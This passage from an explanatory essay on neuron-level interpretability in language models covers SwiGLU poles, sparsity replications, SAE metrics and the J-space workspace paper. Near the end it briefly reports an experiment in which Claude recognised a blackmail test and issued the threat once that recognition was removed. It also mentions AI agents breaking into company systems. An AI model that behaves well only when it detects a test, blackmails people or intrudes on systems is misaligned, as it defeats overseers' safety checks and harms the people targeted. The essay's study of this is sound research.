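The 90% figure counts poles, and a neuron has two of them. The simple ReLU neuron from the first section is either at zero or positive. Qwen, Llama and many other current models use SwiGLU neurons, which can also be strongly negative. Such a neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, called the gate and the up value, and combines them:

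activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU is a smoother version of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. With some invented inputs, the results are:

| Gate | Up | SiLU(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3.93 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | 3.93 | −11.8 |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.8 |
| −8 | 3 | −0.003 | −0.01 |

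In the first two rows, the gate is open and the up value determines the activation's sign. The model multiplies the neuron's fixed output weights by the activation, so positive and negative activations push the output in opposite directions. Each sign is called a pole, and different texts can activate the two poles.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that helps the model output "John". Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" through the reverse of its output weights. Looking up the words that the weights themselves promote would give the words the neuron suppresses.

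Counting poles separately is reasonable for this design, but it changes what the percentage means. A neuron that responds to tax law at one pole and to birds at the other counts as two successes, although it would have counted as polysemantic in older studies. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, then about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and in many of them the two jobs differ.

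### What moves the 90%

In the preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and the team did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. According to a footnote in the essay, the share with one job depends on the threshold for counting weak activations, the depth of the layer, and what the researcher counts as one thing, and published criteria disagree on what counts as one thing.

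One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the *Titanic*. Its weaker activations include stories of other voyages, and steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose that its strongest activation is 10 and that, in a sample of 100,000 tokens, it behaves like this:

| Subject of the text | Tokens | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| The *Titanic* | 100 | 5 to 10 |
| Other voyages | 150 | 3 to 5 |
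| Steam engines | 250 | 1 to 3 |
| Everything else | 99,500 | below 1 |

If researchers look at a neuron's activations above half of its maximum, all of the texts are about the *Titanic*. If they lower the cutoff to 30% of the maximum, only 40% of the texts are, and at 10% only 20% are. If they instead take the top 1% of tokens for the same neuron, they get 1,000 tokens, of which 100 are about the *Titanic* and 500 are about nothing in particular. A judge who accepts "early steamships" as one subject could also count the first 500 tokens as a single job.

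The tool can also make a neuron seem less readable than it is. When the team examined the "unrelated jobs" that the tool had found for the *Titanic* neuron, many turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat". The tool missed this connection because it examined only the words before the activation.

Cammarata says the score is a rough guide that shouldn't be optimised or relied on too heavily, and that it went back into the essay because early reviewers felt lost without a number. In smaller samples that the team examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations. This figure measures something different from the score. For example, a neuron for "diy" and "do it yourself" is not an arbitrary mixture, whether or not one counts it as having a single job.

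The essay compares the audit with two much lower results from 2023. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The audit used different models, tools and definitions from those studies, so the three figures don't show how much more readable neurons have become.

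### What the companion paper tested

Goodfire published the technical results on 10 November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-authored. The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The paper examines whether neurons are sparse, whether they have few functions, and whether short descriptions can predict what they do.

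For the first question, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, repeating the selection for every token. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. For example, a loss of 2.00 would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct next token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

Most of the activations on a given token together have little effect on average loss, so a researcher who wants to explain a prediction can start with the strong ones. But average loss can hide damage to rarer abilities. The paper also discusses restoring the model's reasoning with double-negative activations, where the gate and the up value are both negative (the third row of the SwiGLU table). That suggests some activations matter more than their size implies.

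Sparsity also doesn't measure meaning. A neuron could be silent on 99% of tokens and respond to tax law, birds and Korean poetry on the rest.

The second question is closer to the disputed claim. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations by these connections into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Grouping by connections seems better than asking whether the texts look alike, because two texts that seem unrelated to a person may activate the neuron through the same connections and have the same effect. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes.

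The analysis also compares neurons with random directions, each of which mixes many neurons. This comparison matters as much as the count of modes. If random directions also had one dominant mode, having one would be no reason to prefer neurons, and the result might come from how the method groups activations. If neurons had one dominant mode much more often than random directions did, that would support the claim that neurons are the model's natural units. The paper's abstract gives results for neurons but not for random directions, so it can't settle this alone.

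For the third question, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which another model then used in three tests:

- **Detection:** The model judged whether a neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time against random text. Random text is the easy case, and the base-rate problem applies here too.
- **Simulation:** The researchers removed a neuron, which raised the loss, and replaced it with activations predicted from the description. In the range where the neuron was strongly active, this recovered 73% of the damage that could be recovered.
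- **Writing:** The model wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the best of the three, since it requires the right strength on the right tokens and measures the effect on the model. But the 73% is a share of the loss that restoring a neuron's real activations in the strong range would recover, not of all the loss added by removing the neuron. Suppose removing a neuron adds 10 units of loss, and restoring its real activations in the strong range would recover 8. The simulation then recovers 73% of 8, or 5.8 units, which is 58% of the added loss.

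The writing test shows that the descriptions capture something that strongly activates each neuron, but not that they capture everything that does. For example, a text about Colorado could produce a record activation without revealing that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which is also where the descriptions are most accurate. The results are therefore more useful than a test on arbitrary tokens would be, but they cover only the part of a neuron's behaviour that is easiest to describe.

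### The same test on 23 models

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models, and the other 17 were dense models, in which every token passes through the whole MLP. The group measured how many neurons each model needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%.

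In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models also have many more neurons, so the number needed on each token went up:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
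| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The number of neurons in Gemma 3 grows about 36-fold from the smallest model to the largest, from roughly 37,000 to 1.3 million. The share of neurons needed falls by less than half, so the number needed still grows 20-fold.

The replication also shows that the original 92.2% depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left untouched the shared expert, a part of each layer that processes every token. When inneratom-ai counted its neurons too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together let the model stay within the same loss with 12%. That is still sparser than any of the dense Gemma models, but less striking than the original figure.

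Part of the apparent cleanness may come from the router. If a router sends only numbers to one expert, all of that expert's neurons will seem to specialise in numbers. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai ignored the router and grouped the same tokens by similarity, and the neurons looked almost as selective within these groups. This result may not carry over to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. The researchers have not repeated the check on that model.

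These are good reasons not to generalise from one model, but the post's evidence does not fully support its title. The test did not examine what any neuron means. Even if a model needed 286,000 neurons per token, each could still have a clear description. A fixed percentage is also a stricter limit for a better model, because 2.9% of a loss of 3 is 0.087, while 2.9% of a loss of 2 is 0.058. This could explain some of the increase in neurons.

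Explaining everything a model does on one token would mean reading 286,000 activations, but people usually want to know something narrower. In November 2025, Arora and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, showed that circuits built from plain neurons can be as sparse and as faithful as circuits built from SAE features. The 257 neurons for the Dallas prompt come from this work. A few hundred neurons can account for why a model prefers one answer to another, even if reproducing its full prediction takes hundreds of thousands.

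Transluce's result came almost a year before Cammarata's essay and supports one of the essay's most practical claims, that researchers can trace computations without first training an autoencoder. The result did not depend on 90% of neurons having a single function.

### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most older studies judged a neuron by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked instead at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. For example, the "John" neuron helps the model name both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Texts about the two have almost nothing in common, and an automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. But the neuron's effect is simple, because the same name comes next in both.

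They used the J-lens to put each neuron's contribution into words, and checked their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They report three findings:

- In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.
- A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning in most layers, so researchers can compare neurons from different parts of the model.
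- Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but the neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

The first finding supports Cammarata's view that few neurons are arbitrary mixtures, but it isn't a second measurement of the 90% figure. Each neuron has one fixed list of output weights, so it can respond to a dozen kinds of text and still add one consistent thing to the stream. The J-lens also works mainly with single tokens, so this test could miss a second part of a neuron's contribution that no single word expresses.

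The distinction between what activates a neuron and what it does to the output may explain why neurons did so badly on Puri and colleagues' faithfulness test. If a description is based only on the inputs, a neuron that promotes the word "John" is described as being about passwords and scripture.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, then tested neurons on practical tasks in open models. They chose neurons without labelled examples, using the texts that activate them, their automatically generated descriptions and the words they promote. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models, partly through comparisons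 of each neuron with its version from before the retraining.

That is a respectable result for a method that needs no extra training. As with SAEs, though, a trained classifier is usually the better choice when labelled examples are already available.

### Where superposition could still be

Clean neurons would not rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in well-trained models that are close to full capacity. Linsefors gives four reasons:

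1. Overlap everywhere would create too much noise.
2. The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
3. Correcting the errors that overlap causes would probably cost more than it saves.
4. A method called VPD found fewer working parts in MLPs than there are neurons.

The second reason is easy to see in Llama 3.1 8B. Its 32 layers have 458,752 neurons, which all write to the same 4,096 numbers. That is 112 neurons for each number, so there is far more room in the neurons than in the numbers they write to.

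The fourth is harder to weigh. VPD, which Goodfire developed, divides a model's weights into simple parts and tries to use only a small fraction of them on any input. If MLPs performed more functions than they have neurons, one might expect VPD to find more parts than neurons, but the count depends on how VPD defines a part, just as the number of features in an SAE depends on the size of its dictionary.

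Other researchers at Anthropic still start from the older view that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each contributes to several features, depending on the context (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). They also raise a problem that would remain even if every neuron had a perfect description. Because so many parts communicate through a small residual stream, the weights can appear to connect unrelated parts. They call these interference weights.

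Suppose a neuron for Colorado writes (1, 0.2) to a stream with two numbers, and a later neuron for violins reads only the second number. The weights connect Colorado to violins with a strength of 0.2. If no text activates both neurons, or if the violin neuron's threshold is 0.5, the connection has no effect. Someone reading the whole model from its weights would have to work out which of millions of such connections matter.

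Linsefors's view is consistent with this problem. If superposition is mainly in the residual stream, researchers could have a good label for every neuron and still struggle to explain how the neurons work together.

### The experts' reactions

The essay got an enthusiastic reception online. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" called it an important moment in the history of science, according to Leiphone. Specialists whom MIT Technology Review quoted were more sceptical, as Newsroom America's summary, *Media Monitor* (2026), reports:

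- Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before.
- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of a leading model's workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and objected that the essay leaves the public with unrealistic ideas about the field.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting, but not a significant update to the big picture.

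IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) also reports Nanda's view that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far. Cammarata said the news was not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. The essay's title suggests a finished result about networks, but much of the remaining difficulty may lie in those combinations.

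Potts's criticism came before the companion paper, when the essay's figures for language models came from a preliminary audit, so "hunch" was harsh but understandable. The paper has measurements that others can repeat, and inneratom-ai has already repeated one. It is still fair to ask whether the measurements make the underlying problems easier.

Hilton's 0.01% and the 90% could both be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons to describe, but about 100 billion pairs in which a neuron in one layer could affect a neuron in a later one. If understanding a model means knowing which of these connections matter and what they achieve together, even a perfect description of every neuron would provide very little of that understanding. The 0.01% conveys scale, and there is no agreed way to measure how much of a model is understood.

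*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes a more testable objection. The post argues that the main reason to look inside models is to predict surprising behaviour, so Goodfire's choice of texts matters a lot. It suggests trying gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks, strings known to make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The blogger also asks whether we learn more from an explanation than from reading the prompt.

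Rare modes make this objection stronger. If a neuron's second mode accounts for one in 1,000 of its activations, a sample of 100 activations will miss it about 90% of the time. A description could then do well on every ordinary test and still fail on a rare but important input, such as a jailbreak.

### Which parts of the claim hold up

| Part of the claim | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Researchers misread the famous neurons in InceptionV1 | Fairly good, from the new visualisations and the retrained networks |
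| Superposition does not explain messy neurons | Fairly good for InceptionV1. For language models, Linsefors gives plausible arguments, but the question is open |
| A model depends mostly on its strongest neurons | Good as a share of neurons, though the number per token is large and rises with size |
| About 90% of poles have one main job | Weak for the exact figure. Tigges and colleagues support the idea that most neurons have one dominant function |
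| Researchers can work with neurons directly | Good for circuits and steering. Trained classifiers are still usually better at detection |
| Understanding whole models is now much closer | Little direct evidence, because most of the tests concern neurons one at a time |

The fourth row may soon change, because inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% claim. To be a fair test, the study should use randomly chosen poles and fix the threshold for weak activations before anyone sees the results. Judges should also label random directions, without knowing which are random and which are poles. If 90% of poles and 85% of random directions seemed to have one main job, the 90% would mostly reflect how readily the judges see a main job in any direction. If only 20% of random directions seemed to have one, Cammarata would have a much stronger case, even if the share for poles were well below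 90%.

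## How figures and wording can overstate progress

Cammarata's 90% figure for neuron poles came with a footnote about its limits. An honestly reported figure like that can still mislead people who see it without the footnote. Words such as "understand", even when used honestly, can also mislead by suggesting a test that nobody ran.

### Millions of features

In May 2024, Anthropic announced that it had identified how Claude 3 Sonnet represents "millions of concepts". Its researchers had trained three sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of the model, the largest with about 34 million features.

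Researchers choose the size of a dictionary before training it, so the 34 million is a setting they picked rather than a measurement of the model. About 65% of those features were never active in the texts they checked, which left roughly 12 million. Even that number doesn't measure coverage, the share of the model's concepts that the features include. Suppose a model has 1,000 concepts. A dictionary of 5,000 features could have 25 slightly different features for each of 200 concepts and none for the other 800.

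The researchers did one small test of coverage. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but they found features for only about 60% of them. This percentage is more informative than the 34 million figure because we know how many boroughs there are. Nobody can do the same calculation for the whole model, because there is no list of all the concepts in a language model. The researchers also acknowledged in the announcement that the features were a small subset of what the model had learned, and that finding the rest with the same method would take more computing power than training the model had.

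A month later, OpenAI published an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reports that many of the features were still hard to interpret and many were active with no clear pattern. According to the research institute IAIFI, researchers estimate that a full map of a model like GPT-4 or Claude would need hundreds of millions or even billions of features. If the right number were a billion, 34 million would be about 3% of it. But this is a guess about how many features an SAE would need, which is weak evidence of how many concepts the model has.

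### What "95% of the loss recovered" means

A better way to measure coverage is to replace a layer's activations with the SAE's copy and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. Researchers often summarise the result as "loss recovered":

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with layer zeroed − normal loss)

Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 when researchers set the layer's activations to zero, and is 2.4 when they replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE then recovers 95% of the loss (1 − 0.4/8.0).

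The 95% figure compares the SAE only with a model that researchers have deliberately broken, so it doesn't mean that the SAE captures 95% of what the model does. Zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model deletes everything the model has computed so far, so almost any reasonable copy of the stream will do much better. If the researchers used average activations instead of zeros, the broken model's loss might be 5.0, and the same SAE would then recover only 87%.

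An explanation can get a high score even when its predictions are useless. Researchers tested an explanation of a small network that classifies sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The explanation recovered 72% of the loss, but its own loss was 1.22. Only 26% of the sequences were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave that probability would have had a lower loss, 0.573. The researchers still thought the explanation was meaningful, because the network was very confident and confident mistakes raise the loss sharply.

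The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq has argued that loss recovered gives people the wrong sense of scale. Loss gets harder to reduce as models get better, so a small rise in loss can undo most of what a model gained from training. Bushnaq suggests asking how much less computing power (compute) could have been used to train a model to the same loss.

The invented SAE shows how large the difference can be. Suppose no amount of training can bring the loss below 1.7, and each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the loss above that floor. (DeepMind researchers fitted a roughly similar curve to real models in 2022.) The normal model's loss of 2.0 is 0.3 above the floor, and the loss of 2.4 with the SAE is 0.7 above it. On this curve, reaching a loss of 2.4 takes about 240 times less compute than reaching 2.0. The model with the SAE that recovers 95% of the loss therefore performs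 about as well as a model trained with 0.4% of the original compute.

The same rise of 0.4 would be much less serious in a weak model. Going from 4.0 to 4.4 on this curve is equivalent to using about a third of the compute.

Real SAEs have done better than the invented one, though by less than one might hope. OpenAI estimated that GPT-4 with its activations passed through an SAE performed like a model trained with about ten times less compute. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites this result as 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Bushnaq knew of no better score and guessed that most SAEs would get between 1% and 10%, or worse. These figures are for an SAE at a single layer. Tracing a circuit through SAE features can require SAEs at several layers, and their errors may add up.

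Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 SAE, basically agreed with Bushnaq. Gao called loss recovered "wonky" when the comparison is with zeroed activations, and supported using compute instead. Gao also wanted researchers to measure how well they can explain when each feature is active, which reconstruction doesn't show.

Neel Nanda also accepted the point, but replied that the right curve is usually hard to find. In the example, lowering the floor from 1.7 to 1.5 changes the estimate from 240 times less compute to 44 times less. He usually reports the plain change in loss, which is 0.4 here. He guessed that SAEs could be useful despite a large loss of effective compute, and thought researchers should pay more attention to how useful SAEs are for practical tasks.

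This seems right to me as a matter of reporting.

Readers can calculate the other measures from the three losses, but they can't recover any of the losses from "95%" alone. The compute estimate is uncertain, but it at least shows that the remaining 5% could account for most of the difference between a good model and a mediocre one.

### Scores that are noisy or selected

A comparison between two SAEs can mislead even if everyone agrees on the measure. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited the tests in SAEBench by checking how much a score changes when a test is repeated on the same SAE with a new random seed, whether scores match the truth on artificial SAEs, and whether they can distinguish SAEs at different stages of training.

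Two of the tests failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using them to evaluate SAEs. The other tests were noisier and less able to tell SAEs apart than researchers had assumed. So if repeating a test can move either score by 0.03, a new design that scores 0.72 hasn't clearly improved on an old one that scores 0.70.

Sceptics can also choose a figure that makes their case look stronger. In their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues report that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data, but they leave out the design that recovered 43%. Even 43% is a poor result, but the gap suggests that the choice of design matters a lot, which is different from SAEs failing in general.

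Chosen examples can also make a dictionary of features look more interpretable than it is. If only one feature in 100,000 had a clear meaning, a dictionary of 10 million would still provide 100 clear examples for a paper. A random sample of 30 features would give a much better estimate of how many are clear. If 24 of the 30 were clear, the share for the whole dictionary would probably be between about 65% and 95%.

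One example had a lot of influence in the history of superposition. The 2020 article showed a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into dog neurons. Cammarata says this was the only circuit of its kind in the article and the only one Cammarata ever saw, and knows of no other published example. Researchers had other reasons to take superposition seriously, including the toy networks, but an example so hard to find again was weak evidence about networks in general.

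### Wishful mnemonics

In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND", which made the programs seem to do more than anyone had shown. He called these names "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic is a name that helps a programmer remember what a piece of code is for, and a wishful one describes what the programmer hopes the code does.

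McDermott's remedy was to give the part of a program a name like "G0034" and see whether one could still convince people that it implements some part of understanding. One example was the General Problem Solver, a famous early program that mostly solved puzzles. McDermott thought a duller name that described how it searched would have prevented a lot of needless excitement.

Researchers who interpret language models name parts they didn't write. Calling a feature "deception" is more convenient than calling it "feature 21,407", but the name makes it easy to forget that the evidence may consist of a few texts about liars. Replacing the name with the number makes it clear that "feature 21,407 was inactive" is not a reason to think that a model is being honest.

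The word "understand" has this problem too. The introduction to Cammarata's essay says researchers "can now understand most neurons" in models with up to trillions of parameters. That could mean they can recognise a theme in the texts that activate a neuron, predict its activation on new texts, or predict what happens when someone removes it. Each test is harder than the last, and a person could pass the first but fail the other two. Goodfire's companion paper later gave results for specific tests, which are much easier to discuss than a claim to understand.

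Elsewhere, Cammarata calls the retrained InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network they feel they "mostly understand". This wording is better because it openly reports a feeling. The claim might be true, but another researcher can't check it without knowing what someone who understood the network should be able to do.

### The workspace paper and consciousness

Mental terms caused the most confusion in July 2026, when Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the J-lens. The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised systems in the brain work separately and a shared space makes a small amount of information available to all of them. The researchers argued that the model's J-lens directions, which they call the J-space, play a role similar to that of the shared space.

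Wallstreetcn's *Claude的脑子里，也长出了一块「意识」* (2026) describes several of the experiments. When Claude was asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, "spider" appeared in its J-space before it answered. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, they replaced "France" with "China", and Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency changed to match. When they removed the whole J-space, Claude could still write fluently and classify sentiment, but it almost lost the ability to reason in several steps.

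These results pass McDermott's test. If we call the J-space "G0035", it is still interesting that changing one direction in G0035 changes four different answers. But concluding from this that Claude is conscious would also require a theory of what consciousness is.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed a leading version of the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that, on their theory, being conscious of something just means that information about it has entered the workspace. A machine could in principle be conscious in this sense, but it would need to make selected information available for flexible use, and also to gather information about itself and use it in its reasoning. They were excited that something analogous to the workspace seems to have emerged in a language model.

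People had some reason to connect the paper with consciousness. If Dehaene and Naccache's theory is right, the experiments are relevant evidence, although someone would still have to show that the model meets both conditions. If consciousness requires feelings that go beyond processing information in a certain way, the experiments can't settle the question. The mistake was to report the conclusion as if the paper had established it.

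Anthropic said that its J-space research does not settle whether Claude has any feelings or a consciousness like a person's. Bergmann (2026), who quotes this statement in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, says that both supporters and critics still often took the company to be claiming that its models are conscious.

Some headlines help explain why. Wallstreetcn's headline says that a piece of "consciousness" has grown in Claude's brain, although the summary underneath says that Anthropic describes only a functional similarity. Liu (2026), in *AI开始有意识了吗？*, asks in the headline whether AI has started to become conscious, then warns in the article that people are most likely to misread this point. Tom's Guide's *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'* adds that the "brain space" emerged without programming, which is true of almost everything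 a language model learns.

Anthropic's own wording made its results easier to overstate. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) begins with the thoughts that readers can access in their own brains. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude performs reasoning steps "in its head", and reports that the paper uses the word "conscious" more than 200 times. The count is a little unfair because it would include any sentence that denies a claim about consciousness. Still, Anthropic should expect some readers to miss the disclaimer when it uses this wording.

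Huxiu's *Anthropic研究发现Claude内部自发组织出类人类意识机制的结构* (2026) argues that the attention to consciousness also overshadowed a more important result about safety. In a blackmail test, a pattern in the J-space indicated that Claude had recognised the test before it replied. When the researchers removed that pattern, Claude made the threat. This result bears directly on whether companies can trust their safety tests, and it doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness.

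### "Working hypothesis" and "major moment"

Press coverage of Cammarata's essay was similar. Cammarata calls it an informal research essay and a working hypothesis in its first lines. In *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, Landymore (2026) reported that industry figures had praised it as a "major moment in scientific history", but attributed those words to one researcher at OpenAI. Landymore also mentioned praise from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and explained that readable neurons might let people work out why AI agents misbehave and stop them.

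Landymore says that all this depends on Cammarata being right, and the headline accurately uses the word "claims". But getting from a readable neuron to an explanation of why an agent broke into a company's computers takes several steps, and the essay had tested few of them.

Some of the exaggeration came from the paper's title, not the press. "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" is a flat statement, and someone who saw only the title would not guess that it was a hypothesis. A label like "working hypothesis" helps specialists know how to treat the rest of the text, but it does little for everyone else if it isn't in the title, which is the part people share.

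### Promises with dates

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to have interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This was a goal, not a forecast, and the date has not passed. But in December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team still considered its monitors too unreliable to be a primary line of defence.

The date in Anthropic's goal of detecting "most model problems" by 2027 makes the goal look more precise than it is. Nobody can count the problems that haven't been noticed, so it is unclear what total "most" refers to. Anthropic could make the goal testable by using models with planted problems, like the 56 in *AuditBench*. If a tool found the problem in 40 of them, it would have detected 71%. Judging that result would also require knowing how often the tool reports problems in normal models, and whether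 real problems are harder to find than planted ones.

If Anthropic doesn't set such a test in advance, people will probably disagree in 2027 about whether it succeeded. The tools could produce some impressive audits and still miss a serious problem, so supporters and critics could both have good evidence for their view.

### Companies with something to gain

Goodfire says it aims to make AI that people can understand, debug and shape like software. That business looks more promising if neural networks are already readable. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, and that Altman and other leaders spoke with the start-up several times in the summer of 2026. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. A second article from The Information,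 *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks.

OpenAI had considered paying billions of dollars for the research, which may have influenced its praise. But Altman may equally have wanted to buy Goodfire because the work seemed good.

Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire, and the fellows who found partial support for reading neurons directly were working in Anthropic's programme. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would assess OpenAI's models. The rules for these assessments cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Anyone who relies on Goodfire's assessment should know about the talks and whether they have ended.

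Huxiu makes a similar argument about Anthropic. It says that when competing models have similar abilities, one with an apparent inner life stands out, and that no benchmark can refute this selling point. This is a plausible explanation of why a company might choose such wording, but it is a guess about motives and has no bearing on whether changing "spider" to "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

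Almost everyone who knows enough to judge this research has some stake in it. Nanda works for a competitor of both companies, and academics have their own earlier work to defend. A stake is not enough to refute a claim, or we would have to reject the criticism too, but it is a reason to look for data, code and tests by people who gain nothing from the result. The replication by inneratom-ai is more useful here than information about who invested in whom.

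### Questions to ask about an announcement

- What is the total? Features for 60% of London's boroughs tell us something about coverage, but 34 million features do not.
- What does the percentage compare the result with? An SAE that recovers 95% of the loss relative to a broken model might leave a model worth less than 1% of the original training compute.
- Would the score change if someone repeated the test? Chanin found that several SAE tests are noisier than researchers had assumed.
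- How did the researchers choose the example or figure? The car circuit was the only one of its kind, and the 9% in Korznikov and colleagues' abstract leaves out the design that recovered 43%.
- Does the claim still sound impressive with a neutral name? The experiments on the J-space do, but the step to consciousness needs a separate theory.
- What should someone who "understands" the model be able to do? Cammarata's essay uses the word for neurons without saying.
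- Did the authors make the claim in the headline? Anthropic denied having shown that Claude is conscious, and Cammarata called the essay a working hypothesis.
- What result would count as missing the goal? Amodei's goal has a date but no agreed way to count "most model problems".
- Who gains if people believe it, and has anyone else checked? OpenAI's talks with Goodfire are a good reason to look for independent tests of the neuron claims, but they don't show that the claims are false.
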